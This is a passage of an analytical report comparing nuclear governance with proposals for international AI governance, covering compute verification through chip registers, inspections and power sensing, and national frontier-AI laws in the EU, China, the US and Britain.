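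The variety of reactor designs is the weakest of the explanations, because it makes inspection harder but not impossible. It helps explain why the convention relies more on principles than on detailed standards. But aircraft designs vary too, and safeguards inspectors adapt their methods to facilities as different as research reactors and reprocessing plants. By 2006 the IAEA had written about 70 safety standards that countries with different reactors could use.

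Governments' desire to control their own energy policy explains more of what they did. Countries with large programmes opposed IAEA controls in the early 1990s, several of them resisted random reviews in 2011, and the United States opposed the Swiss amendment. A foreign inspector with power to close a reactor could cut a country's electricity supply and cost its industry billions. But most of the world accepts safeguards, which also intrude on sovereignty, so a dislike of interference cannot fully explain the opposition.

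The difference probably comes from who would have been inspected. In 1968 the United States and the Soviet Union wanted other countries to accept inspection, offered access to nuclear technology in exchange, and exempted themselves. A safety inspectorate would have inspected their own power stations. When the Swiss amendment came up, the United States had more reactors than any other country.

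## 2020–2025: The nuclear agency is proposed as a model for AI, and critics answer

The nuclear field divides oversight between an international agency and national regulators. In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) asked how much of AI governance a single body should handle. They drew mostly on trade, where the World Trade Organization oversees most of the rules, and on the environment, where hundreds of treaties overlap.

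### One body or many

A central body has more power than scattered ones. Negotiators of environmental treaties, for example, have avoided trade measures for fear of conflicting with the World Trade Organization's rules. Scattered bodies can also work against one another. Under the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, countries switched to hydrofluorocarbons, which are potent greenhouse gases, and nearly three decades passed before they amended the protocol to limit these gases. Attending the meetings of many separate bodies also costs more, which shuts out poorer countries and charities.

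However, large negotiations are slow. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree on cutting tariffs by 26 per cent. In the round that began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to agree on a cut of 38 per cent. A central body may also adapt badly to new technology, and companies that want to influence it need to lobby in only one place. With separate bodies, governments can move a dispute to a more favourable forum, which may weaken the rules or, as with the ban on landmines, break a deadlock. Separate bodies may also learn to coordinate without a central one, though in trade this took decades.

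Cihon and his co-authors also describe a trade-off between strict rules and wide membership. The Non-Proliferation Treaty partly avoided this trade-off by imposing strict inspection on nearly everyone except the five powers that would have been hardest to persuade. The Convention on Nuclear Safety attracted members by requiring little of them. An AI treaty could hardly follow the Non-Proliferation Treaty's approach, because exempting the strongest countries would exempt most of the AI worth inspecting.

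Cihon and colleagues concluded that the effect of centralization depends on how the central body is designed. One with a coherent set of issues could do good, but locking in a badly designed one might be "a fate worse than fragmentation". For now, they recommended monitoring whether existing bodies contradicted one another, cooperated and filled gaps. This was sensible advice in 2020, but they did not say how much failure would justify creating a new body.

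### What OpenAI asked for

In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told the US Senate that the creation of the IAEA was a precedent for regulating AI, as Röhrlich recounts. Later that month he and two colleagues published OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). They used "superintelligence" to mean future systems far more capable than a human-level general AI.

They proposed "something like an IAEA" for any project above a threshold of capability, or of resources such as compute. The authority could inspect systems, test whether they met safety standards and require audits. It could also limit how widely a company deployed a system and set security requirements for it. Companies would adopt parts of this voluntarily at first, and individual countries could then implement it. The authority would concentrate on existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival, and leave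 countries to decide matters such as what an AI may say.

Like the nuclear arrangement, OpenAI's proposal gives an international body a narrow remit and leaves the rest to governments, but it divides responsibility differently. International nuclear safeguards cover the deliberate diversion of nuclear material, while national regulators handle accidents. OpenAI divided dangers by severity, whatever their cause, so its international body would also be responsible for preventing the worst accidents. A nuclear agency with equivalent powers would account for a plant's plutonium, test its cooling system, set requirements for its fences and limit its output. The nearest precedent is the IAEA's power to approve the designs of the few reactors it assists.

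If a company lost control of a superintelligent system, people everywhere could suffer, so the home government should not be the only judge of the risk. That is a good reason to move some authority from national regulators to an international body. But OpenAI's proposal would leave national regulators mainly with weaker models and political questions about speech, which is much less than nuclear regulators have.

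The threshold was also convenient for OpenAI. The company considered the risks of 2023's systems, including its own, comparable to those of other internet technologies, and wanted no licences or audits for models well below the threshold. It did not explain who would run the authority or what would happen if a government refused to admit inspectors.

### Standards for safety, monitoring for rivalry

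Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, came closer to the nuclear division. The group, which included researchers at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, listed eight functions that international bodies might perform. Four concern research and access to AI. The other four concern rules, and the group judged which purposes each would serve:

| Function | Making AI development and use safe | Managing rivalry between states |
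|---|---|---|
| Set safety standards | Yes | No |
| Help countries apply the standards | Yes | No |
| Monitor compliance | Maybe | Yes |
| Control inputs such as chips | Maybe | Yes |

The IAEA works in much the same way, issuing standards and advice for safety and carrying out inspections for security. The proposed "Advanced AI Governance Organization" would also combine both functions. The two "maybes" concern whether outsiders should check safety as well as advise on it, a question the nuclear powers settled in favour of national control.

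Ho and colleagues also described monitoring options that vary in how intrusive they are. The least intrusive is for governments to report on themselves, as they do under the Paris climate agreement. A more intrusive option is for international bodies to audit whether governments' regulations meet a common standard, as they do in aviation and shipping. The most intrusive is to find and inspect large data centres, somewhat as the IAEA inspects nuclear plants. The more intrusive the monitoring, the harder it may be to get governments to agree to it.

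### Certifying governments instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) developed the middle option in detail. It proposed an International AI Organization that would certify countries' regulatory systems rather than companies or models.

The organisation would first agree on minimum standards with national regulators. Each country would then license the training and release of models above a compute threshold (10²⁴ operations, for example), the companies that train them, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. A developer would have to describe its data, hardware and training procedure to the national regulator before starting. The developer or a third party would evaluate the model's risks, and the regulator could check that the training had used the declared chips. The international organisation would examine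 whether each country had adopted these rules and could enforce them.

To enforce the certificate, certified countries would refuse goods made with AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries chips. The scheme borrows from civil aviation, where a UN agency, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), audits each state's oversight of its airlines. If American officials find a country's oversight below ICAO standards, they can bar its airlines from the United States.

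The group also suggested making these restrictions a condition of certification. Punishing a violator normally costs the countries that do it, so each hopes others will act. Under this rule, a country that kept trading freely with the violator would risk its own certificate. But if one large market left the system, others might follow.

The Convention on Nuclear Safety has no comparable certification system, and a country with a weak regulator loses no trade. If other governments had been able to withhold a certificate, they could have threatened Japan's trade in reactors and fuel until Japan made its regulator independent.

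National regulators would handle close contact with companies because testing an advanced model may reveal how its developer built it. Trager and colleagues describe these regulators as a "firewall" between companies' secrets and international officials. West Germany and Japan similarly feared losing industrial secrets when they negotiated safeguards. But IAEA inspectors can measure plutonium themselves, whereas the AI organisation would depend on what a national regulator chose to tell it. It would monitor companies directly only where a government asked, mainly to help countries that could not afford their own regulator. A government determined to protect a favoured company could probably withhold a good deal of information from the organisation.

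The scheme covers only civilian AI, so it would strengthen safety but leave most security verification to a later agreement. Trager's group limited it this way because arms control is slow and companies were building most of the leading models. American firms invested about $47 billion in AI in 2022, compared with the government's $3 billion.

Enforcing it against the leading countries would be the hardest part. Losing access to American airports is a serious threat to a small country's airline, but few countries could do without American or Chinese AI. Customs officers would also find it harder to tell whether a particular AI model helped design an imported product, such as a pump, than to turn away an aircraft. Trager's group acknowledged that software is harder to control than physical goods, and that the great powers' interests diverge more over AI than they did over stopping the spread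 of nuclear weapons.

### Software, chips and copies

Critics of the nuclear model replied within weeks of OpenAI's proposal. A summer 2023 article from CIRSD, a foreign-policy institute, lists AI experts such as Rumman Chowdhury and Gary Marcus as supporters of an IAEA for AI, and several nuclear specialists as opponents.

Ian Stewart, one of those specialists, accepted in *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence* (2023) that safeguards give confidence about nuclear material. But according to the summary of his article in Digital Watch's *Should IAEA inspire AI governance?*, AI is hard to safeguard in the same way because it is intangible.

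The usual reply is that inspectors could count chips instead. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) rejects most of the analogy but agrees that AI and nuclear weapons both need finite physical inputs. It estimates that the United States and China together have more than two thirds of the world's computing power for AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) describes two works that develop the reply. Mauricio Baker, in a study of arms control, argues that focusing on chips could make verification no harder than problems that nuclear inspectors have already managed. Girish Sastry and colleagues are more cautious, because chips emit no radiation that would reveal them and the release of model weights has no nuclear parallel.

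Klyman and Piliero stress that last difference most. Intelligence agencies can notice a country shipping reactors or centrifuges, but once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy them and cheaply remove the model's safeguards with a little more training. Klyman and Piliero would therefore concentrate on restraining what states do with AI. They cite the Incidents at Sea Agreement, in which the United States and the Soviet Union restricted dangerous manoeuvres but not the navies themselves. A similar agreement could require countries to give notice of AI accidents or large training runs.

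The difficulty of recalling a model is a good argument for checking it before release, as Trager's licences would do. But a later developer may be able to build an equivalent for much less. Ho's group cites estimates that the compute cost of reaching a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, if a model costs $100 million to train today, the cost of matching it after *t* years is:

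$100 million × 10^(−t/2)

This comes to $10 million after two years and $1 million after four. Regulators would have to keep lowering a compute threshold until it covered more developers than they could inspect. The IAEA does not have this problem, because the significant quantity of plutonium has stayed at eight kilograms. Chip controls can probably delay the spread of a dangerous ability by some years, which may be very valuable if governments use the time to prepare defences.

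### A disputed danger

Hiroshima showed what an atomic bomb could do, but Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, found no "hard scientific evidence" of a catastrophic and existential risk from AI. They thought that fear of such a risk distracted people from harms already taking place. Stewart makes the related point that states must agree that a threat is credible, and agree on what it consists of, before they will act together.

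Afina and Lewis were judging the much weaker models of June 2023. Wasil (2024) points out in *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* that governments at the first AI Safety Summit, in November 2023, recognised the potential for "serious, even catastrophic harm". Their statement fell far short of the shared fear of nuclear war, but even that fear did not produce agreement in 1946, a year after Hiroshima. Agreement came only when the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to stop others from getting the bomb.

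Afina and Lewis also object that AI is a general-purpose technology, with uses throughout society. The 2023 proposals mostly answer this objection by covering only the most powerful models, but Ho's group warns that a frontier model may be outdated and widely available a year later.

Klyman and Piliero take the objection further, arguing that the same AI system can help a chemist find a drug or a terrorist make a nerve agent, whereas nuclear work has a clear line between civil and military uses and reprocessing is unique to bomb-making. This overstates the contrast. Japan built Rokkasho to reprocess fuel from civil power stations, and the American consultants of 1946 distrusted inspection because peaceful and military work had so much in common. IAEA inspectors deal with the overlap by tracking nuclear material, which is easier than tracking every use of a chatbot.

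Afina and Lewis instead recommend approving AI products in stages, as the US Food and Drug Administration does with medicines. An international agency would assess the science and could combine this with standards and regulation. Although they reject nuclear safeguards as a model, their proposal is close to how nuclear safety already works, which is roughly national approval supported by international expertise. They discuss the IAEA's safeguards and its promotion of nuclear energy, but not its safety work.

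### Inspectors without force

Wasil's article examines what happens when inspectors find a violation. The IAEA cannot itself punish Iran, and the 2015 nuclear deal weakened badly after the United States left it in 2018. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons can send inspectors at 12 hours' notice. It suspended some of Syria's privileges in 2021, but Russia protected Syria from harsher measures in the UN Security Council. In 2024 the United States concluded that Russian troops had used chemical weapons in Ukraine, but the organisation did not open an official investigation.

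An AI inspectorate that relied on the Security Council would face the worst form of this problem, because the United States and China can each veto action against themselves. It would also be slow. The IAEA's Board found Iran in breach in June 2025 but did not report it to the Council until September 2026, long enough for a frontier model to become outdated. Trager's group preferred trade measures partly for this reason.

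Wasil nevertheless thinks inspection is worthwhile, because governments need trustworthy information even when they disagree about what to do with it. Later events in Iran support his view. Inspectors could not reach the bombed sites, but other governments knew from the inspectors' earlier measurements roughly how much enriched uranium was unaccounted for. Wasil also argues that an AI agreement could succeed without being permanent, if it lasted long enough for researchers to learn how to control advanced systems, perhaps 10, 30 or 50 years.

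### Is non-proliferation the wrong aim?

In June 2025, AI Frontiers published a broader criticism, *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*. The commentary describes the nuclear regime as essentially an export cartel, which works only if its members control something that nobody else can obtain. It argues that chips don't meet this condition, because smugglers have moved them to China, Chinese firms may learn to make equivalents, and better algorithms reduce the number needed. It adds that the strategic value of AI rises gradually with its performance, whereas even one crude nuclear weapon changes a country's position.

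These are good reasons to doubt that a few countries could keep powerful AI to themselves. They are weaker arguments against verification between countries that already have it, since two rivals could agree to limit the size of their training runs without trying to stop anyone else from using AI. AI Frontiers also concedes that superintelligence, the case for which OpenAI had proposed an agency like the IAEA, might give its creator a lasting advantage, although it considers the concept unproven.

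### Which parts of the nuclear record scholars used

Sophia Hatz, a researcher at Uppsala University, reviewed 43 works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for AI, and sorted them into four groups. The first studies the early years of nuclear history, including the failed Baruch Plan. The second concerns military strategy and adapts ideas such as deterrence. The third discusses international institutions, often the IAEA. The fourth, which is relatively new, concerns domestic safety regulation. It borrows from bodies such as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission the idea that a developer should have to show that its risks are acceptably low.

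Hatz defends the analogy against critics who list the differences between the two technologies, arguing that even if they differ, researchers can learn from nuclear failures, borrow concepts, or take ambitious proposals more seriously because statesmen once took similar ones seriously. This is a reasonable defence of studying nuclear history, but it gives little support for copying a particular institution, which does depend on the similarities.

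The review groups international institutions and domestic safety regulation separately, so the literature covers both halves of the nuclear arrangement. But Hatz describes no work that examines the division between safeguards and safety as a model, and mentions neither the Convention on Nuclear Safety nor the World Association of Nuclear Operators. Of the works reviewed, Cha's *Towards an international regulatory framework for AI safety* (2024) comes closest, because it draws on the IAEA's safety rules instead of its safeguards. Law and Ho examine the agency's "dual mission", but they mean promoting and controlling nuclear technology.

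Much of the debate was about an "IAEA for AI" with powers over safety that the IAEA itself mostly lacks. Wasil describes the usual proposal as a body that would be responsible for safe AI development, set and monitor safety standards, and spread the benefits of AI. Most proposals to limit an international AI body to security date from 2025 or later.

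## 2023–2026: What an international AI inspectorate could count and check

An international body needs something to inspect before it can verify an AI agreement. The IAEA inspects nuclear material, and most researchers who have looked for an equivalent in AI have chosen specialised computer chips.

### What would play the part of plutonium

Plutonium is scarce, instruments can detect its radiation, operators can weigh it, and the amount is a guide to the danger. AI has four main candidates for the same role:

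| Candidate | Scarce? | Detectable? | Countable? | Tied to danger? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI chips | Yes, few firms can make them | During manufacture and sale, less so afterwards | Yes, one by one | Loosely, as they have many harmless uses |
| Large data centres | Fairly | Yes, by satellite above a certain size | Yes | Loosely |
| Large training runs | Yes, at the frontier | Hardly, from outside | Only with the operator's records | More closely, though less so as methods improve |
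| Model weights | No, copying is nearly free | No | No | Most closely |

Items closer to the danger are harder for an inspectorate to count. A terrorist group would want a model's weights, but no inspectorate could keep a useful inventory of the copies. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, pointed out that consumer chips are enough to run a copy, and Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, reports that Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, hosted more than two million public models by 2025.

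Chips are the most practical thing for inspectors to count, even though their link to danger is weak. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) compares them with the other ingredients of AI. Data and algorithms take up almost no space, electricity has many other uses, and engineers can change jobs. Chips are bulky and specialised enough for inspectors to track them without prying into much else. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) adds that chips should remain worth tracking even if AI methods change, because every model has to run on hardware.

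The supply of AI chips is also unusually concentrated. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines, three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need, and TSMC in Taiwan produces almost all the advanced processors. The consultants who studied atomic energy in 1946 hoped to control the bomb through uranium. Inspectors would have fewer points to monitor in the AI chip industry than there are uranium mines in the world.

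### Shavit's design and Baker's six layers

Shavit developed the first detailed scheme, using the IAEA as a precedent. Chips would record traces of their computations, their owners would keep a record of every training run, and governments would maintain a directory of who owned which chips. Inspectors would examine a random sample of the chips.

Baker and colleagues turned this into a broader framework based on the IAEA's distinction between correct and complete declarations. A declaration is correct if the owner did the computing it describes. It is complete if the owner did no other large-scale computing, at known or hidden data centres. Inspectors must also test whether the declared models and data comply with the agreement. Because a cheat has to get past only one of these checks, the system is about as reliable as the weakest one.

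One proposal combines six "layers" of evidence: security features inside the chips, devices that tap the data passing between chips, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Ideally, each layer could detect every kind of violation without the others. A government that defeated the chips' security features would still have to evade the sensors and keep its engineers quiet.

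### Registering the chips

Chip accounting would begin at the factory. Manufacturers often burn a serial number into each chip, and inspectors could use a register to track that number through packaging, shipping, sale and resale. If chips disappeared, the last recorded holder would have to explain. In 2023, Shavit counted fewer than two dozen plants that could make sufficiently advanced chips, so inspectors could watch production much as nuclear inspectors watch fuel plants.

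Inspectors could also check the locations of registered chips remotely. A trusted server sends a chip a coded question and times the answer. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. The owner can delay the reply but cannot speed it up. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites an estimate that several dozen servers could cover the world for less than $1 million over several years. The method fails if someone extracts a chip's secret key and answers from another machine.

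Older chips are a problem for both methods. Companies had sold hundreds of thousands by 2023, many without the necessary security features, and governments may be unable to find some of them.

### Declarations and visits

Owners would next declare where they keep their chips and what they use them for. Baker and colleagues expect the locations to be easier to obtain than the uses. A list of data centres could help an enemy choose targets, but the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. A record of what the chips computed contains the company's models and methods, which would be valuable to a rival.

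Inspectors could visit a data centre during construction to look for hidden rooms, as the IAEA checks nuclear plants for hidden pipes. Later they would ask for randomly selected chips, compare their serial numbers, look for signs of tampering and read the chips' records. An owner who did not want foreigners in the building could send the chips to a neutral site, because the servers that hold them are easy to remove.

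Shavit estimated that about 232 inspectors could police training runs of 10²⁵ operations worldwide, with a 90 per cent chance of detecting a violation within 30 days of its end. The estimate assumed that there were ten million chips, that all of them kept the required records, and that each inspector carried out a thousand chip inspections a year. For comparison, the IAEA had 280 active inspectors in 2021.

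Koopmanschap and Barten cite a world total of 20.2 million AI chips. By Shavit's formula, inspections rise in proportion to the number of chips, so the same job would now take about 470 inspectors. Bigger runs are easier to catch because they leave traces on more chips, so enforcing a limit of 10²⁶ operations would take only about 47 inspectors. Staffing therefore looks manageable. Getting trustworthy records from the chips is harder, because today's chips were not built to keep them.

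### Measuring power and traffic

An inspector who finds a chip in its rack does not know what the chip has been computing. Power meters give a rough idea, since training a large model uses a lot of electricity for weeks. Ansari describes software that recognised AI training correctly 95 per cent of the time from power use, network traffic and similar measurements. But no operators in those tests tried to disguise their work, and a treaty inspector would have to assume that some would.

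Baker and colleagues propose a form of accounting that resembles the material balance in a nuclear plant:

unexplained computing = computing the chips performed − computing in declared jobs

Inspectors would estimate the first quantity from sensor readings of power use and other physical signs. If the declared jobs ran unusually slowly, or the chips used more electricity than those jobs required, the operator might be running undeclared work. The estimate would have a margin of error, as plutonium measurements do, because inspectors would be inferring a chip's activity from outside.

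Network taps would give more direct evidence by logging a random sample of the data passing between machines. Logging all of it would require redesigning some of the most advanced equipment in the data centre. A simpler approach is to monitor only the data that enters or leaves a cluster. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes that inspectors make a time-stamped fingerprint of all this traffic, and that the operator later show that its declared jobs account for it. This could work well at a known site, but it cannot reveal an undeclared one.

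### Confirming a declared training run

The most ambitious step is to prove that a run took place as the operator described. A large model does not fit on one chip, so each chip holds part of its weights. In Shavit's design, software built into the chip pauses at random moments, about once every ten days, and computes a hash of that part. A hash is a short code that identifies the data, because finding different data with the same code is practically impossible.

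The operator keeps a transcript of the training, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the weights. When inspectors find a fingerprint on a chip, the operator must produce the transcript of the training run that led to it. The two sides then repeat parts of the training on computers they both trust, with no outside connection, and check whether the result is nearly the same. This lets the inspectors learn whether the run obeyed the rules without taking the model or data away. They could even test the finished model for forbidden abilities, which would bring them close to assessing its safety.

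An operator might forge a transcript. For example, it could present one long run as several short ones, each starting where the last ended. Shavit proposes requiring every run to start from random weights generated by a known formula, so that inspectors can tell if a run started from already trained weights. But Shavit had no efficient method that provably detects every forgery, and Baker and colleagues still listed the problem as open two years later. Inspectors also need a way to check scientific work done on AI chips, such as climate modelling, or they must exempt some chips.

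The chips themselves may be untrustworthy. Baker and colleagues mention a graduate student who used a laptop to break the security of an Intel module in 2020. Replacing four million insecure chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. China and the United States would also each have reason to doubt security features designed by the other's companies.

Ansari suggests a realistic standard: tampering should leave visible evidence, as it does with an IAEA seal. A government laboratory can open and alter one chip, but altering thousands would cost far too much. A secret weakness that the designer or manufacturer builds into every chip is a more serious danger, because an inspector who compares two chips will find them identical.

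### When 33,000 chips are missing

A worked example shows which of these gaps matters most. Suppose an agreement forbids unapproved training runs of 10²⁶ operations, and each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. That is about 40 per cent of the theoretical speed of Nvidia's H100, a chip many of these studies use as a unit. There are 86,400 seconds in a day, so the run needs:

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 86,400) ≈ 2.9 million chip-days

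If a country had a million chips and 33,000 were missing from the accounts, it could use the missing ones to finish the run in about 88 days.

Those chips are 3.3 per cent of the total, the same proportion as the smallest plutonium loss that a yearly balance can reliably detect at a large reprocessing plant. Plutonium dissolved in acid has no serial number, so the operator must estimate how much is in the tanks. Chips come in whole units. If inspectors choose *n* serial numbers at random and ask to see those chips, the chance that at least one is missing is:

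1 − 0.967ⁿ

With 90 chips, the chance is 95 per cent. An honest owner will have lost or broken a few, but should be able to produce the remains or the paperwork. An inspectorate could account for chips far more exactly than for plutonium.

However, the 33,000 chips might never have been listed, so inspectors would not ask for them. Or all million chips might be listed and in their racks, with some secretly working on the forbidden run. Inspectors would then have to rely on measurements of use, which would again have a margin of error. If the sensors could account for a country's computing only to within a few per cent, the country could hide the entire run without moving any chips.

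Smugglers have already diverted large numbers of chips. According to Gomes, American prosecutors broke up a network that had used false shipping papers to smuggle at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. At $30,000 each, that is about 5,300 chips, which would take roughly a year and a half to complete the run in the example. One such network would therefore supply too few chips for a quick violation, but six could supply enough to finish the run in about 90 days.

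### Looking for undeclared sites

Koopmanschap and Barten think verification is most likely to fail first at finding hidden sites. Public information links 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to a particular company. They expect that investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for, enough for 30 simultaneous runs of the size in the example. Many of those chips are probably in ordinary data centres whose owners have nothing to hide, but nobody can verify this from sales records.

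Satellites can find large data centres. Ten thousand H100 chips draw about 10 megawatts and need cooling towers that look out of place on such a small building. One image-recognition program found every data centre above that size in its test sample and missed all four of the smaller ones. Four is a small sample, and intelligence agencies may have better methods, but there are convincing physical reasons why smaller sites are harder to spot. A site with a thousand chips can use the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or hotel, and a hundred chips fit in a shipping container.

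Electricity records have similar limits. A 2023 estimate put the number of data centres above 10 megawatts at 335 to 1,325, a manageable number for an agency the size of the IAEA. But at least 10,000 data centres use more than 0.1 megawatts. Smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency miners also draw steady power, so suspicious electricity use can at most justify an inspection.

The 33,000 chips in the example would draw about 33 megawatts and would be hard to hide in one place, though a determined government might put them underground. It could also spread them over 33 sites with a thousand chips each. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) points out that training across sites is less efficient and so requires more chips, which makes it harder to evade a good register. But the extra chips could be old, unregistered ones. Harack and colleagues assume that distributed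 training will soon lose little efficiency, which is the safer assumption for a treaty meant to last.

Whistleblowers may report AI projects that satellites miss. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for Gemini. A secret project of that size would have many potential whistleblowers, although the number will fall as AI takes over more of the engineering. Intelligence agencies could also pass on what they learn, as they have often done for the IAEA. Without such sources, an AI inspectorate could miss a hidden programme, as the IAEA did in Iraq.

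If governments tracked every new chip from the factory, the search for hidden stocks would mostly be a one-time task at the start of an agreement. This is a strong reason to begin registering chips well before anyone negotiates a treaty.

### Which methods are ready

Ansari rated 20 hardware methods by how close they are to use. The ratings for the main steps are uneven:

| Step | Usable now | Needs engineering | Needs research |
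|---|---|---|---|
| Track chips | Analysis of trade data | Register of individual chips; location checks by software | Location checks that resist physical tampering |
| Visit sites | Physical inspection | | |
| Measure use | Cloud companies' records; power meters; recognition of AI training with a cooperative operator | Recognition when the operator is trying to cheat | Tamper-resistant counters inside chips |
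| Confirm workloads | | Reports from security features already on sale | Proof of training; reports that could withstand a hostile government |

The methods a treaty would need most are the least developed. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would take 18 months to four years to develop the necessary hardware, and that it would take another four years to spread widely. By then China may make more of its own advanced chips, and the few manufacturers that could now enforce a common standard may no longer be able to.

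Harack and colleagues judge that states cannot yet verify compliance with rules on computing in data centres, but could do so after about five years of serious effort. Their plan adds special-purpose devices to data centres and creates a jointly checked facility for analysing the results, so it need not wait for a new generation of chips. Harack's *AI Verification* (*Lawfare*, 2026) argues that such tools could spare governments and companies from exposing their secrets. The five-year forecast is easier to believe for known data centres than for hidden ones, and it depends on effort that had barely begun. The main grants that Baker and colleagues could find for this kind of hardware were $4.1 million in 2024 and an expected $2–10 million announced in 2025.

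Some useful work requires no new hardware. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) looked for AI counterparts to 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate states, and discussed three in detail. Krawec rated open-source monitoring as highly feasible. The IAEA's system gathers news, scientific papers, social media posts and company announcements twice a day, and analysts check the entries. Independent researchers could build a similar system for monitoring AI without permission from any government or company.

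Krawec gave voluntary reporting a medium rating because AI companies already publish some information about their models but can stop whenever they choose. Hardware inventories, the closest match to nuclear accounts, received a low rating because no central body exists that could require companies to submit them. The ratings measure how soon a tool could be introduced. They are a poor guide to how well it would detect cheating, since a government that wants to hide a data centre is unlikely to announce it in the press.

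### Why a fixed threshold loses meaning

Most proposals require approval for training runs that use more than a set amount of compute. As training methods improve, developers can reach the same abilities with less compute, so regulators have to keep lowering the threshold, and smaller runs are easier to hide.

Suppose, for illustration, that better methods cut the operations needed for a given dangerous ability to a third each year. The chips in the table are H100s, and the run still takes 88 days:

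| Years from now | Operations needed | Chips needed | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 33,000 | 33 megawatts |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 3,700 | 3.7 megawatts |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 410 | 0.4 megawatts |

After two years, the site would be too small for satellites to identify reliably. After four, it would be one of many thousands of small data centres, and the training run would fall far below the original limit. Faster chips would shrink the site further. Shavit hoped that old, untracked chips would matter less as newer ones overtook them, but better methods also make the old chips more useful.

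Developers can also stay under a training-compute threshold without waiting for better methods. Ansari describes how they can train a small model on a larger one's answers, or improve an existing model with less than 1 per cent of the compute used to train it. They can let a model compute for longer when it answers a question, which adds nothing to the training total. A company could also divide a large run among several cloud providers so that none of them sees enough to report.

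Regulators therefore have reasons both to raise and to lower a compute threshold. European Union law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Compute for the largest models has doubled about every six months, so that threshold covers a growing number of ordinary products, and some experts have recommended raising it to 10²⁶. Raising it makes sense if the aim is to watch the most advanced models, but regulators who want to keep a particular ability from dangerous people have to lower it.

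Koopmanschap and Barten found that proposed treaties set limits on training ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations, a factor of a thousand. The strictest proposal would require monitoring groups of as few as 16 H100 chips, which fit in two servers. An agency could register such a large number of small clusters if their owners declared them, but it would have little chance of finding undeclared ones.

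Baker and colleagues conclude that verification probably cannot prevent developers from reaching a given AI capability indefinitely. It could keep the newest models under oversight long enough for governments to understand what those models can do and prepare defences before others catch up. Governments could gain more time by limiting chip production or large-scale research into better algorithms, but those limits would be costly and would need their own inspectors.

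## 2023–2026: National AI safety rules and the beginnings of peer review

An inspectorate that counts chips can find out where developers could have trained a powerful model, but someone else has to judge whether the model is safe to release. As of December 2026, national governments, the European Commission and, to a large extent, the developers are responsible for that judgment.

### Who assesses a model

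The European Union has the most complete law. Its AI Act of 2024 requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents. In July 2025 the Commission published a code of practice with more detail. A company that signs it writes a safety framework covering weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. The company itself proposes how much of each risk is acceptable and sends a report to the Commission's AI Office by the time the model goes on sale. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, but Meta refused.

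The AI Office does not license models, so a company can launch one without waiting for approval. But the office can demand documents and test a model itself. Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine a developer that ignores the request. The EU leaves reactor licensing to its member states, but it gave the Commission sole power to enforce the rules for these models.

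China's binding rules mostly concern what a chatbot tells the public. Under measures in force since August 2023, a company whose generative AI service could sway public opinion must carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator. The accompanying standard lists 31 risks, beginning with content that violates "core socialist values". Testers ask the model at least 1,000 questions, and at least 90 per cent of the answers must be acceptable. The regulator can order corrections and suspend the service. The measures do not apply to a model that its developer does not offer to the public.

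A test of this kind suits common faults better than rare disasters. Suppose a model answered all 1,000 questions acceptably. The highest failure rate still compatible with that result, at 95 per cent confidence, would be:

1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.003, or 0.3 per cent

A service that received a million such questions a day could still fail 3,000 times.

In the United States, the binding rules come from the states. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies most fully to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) groups this law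 with New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which share its main requirements.

The weakness of these laws is that the developer largely writes its own standard. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint from an American advocacy group, distinguishes between checking whether a company follows its safety framework and checking whether the framework is good enough. The state laws deal mainly with the first. A nuclear regulator checks both, and would not let a utility decide how much meltdown risk is acceptable.

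Britain has no law requiring anyone to assess a frontier model. Its AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, is among the world's most experienced government testers, but developers give it access by agreement and it cannot delay a release.

| | Who must assess | Against what standard | Who checks | What the authority can order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
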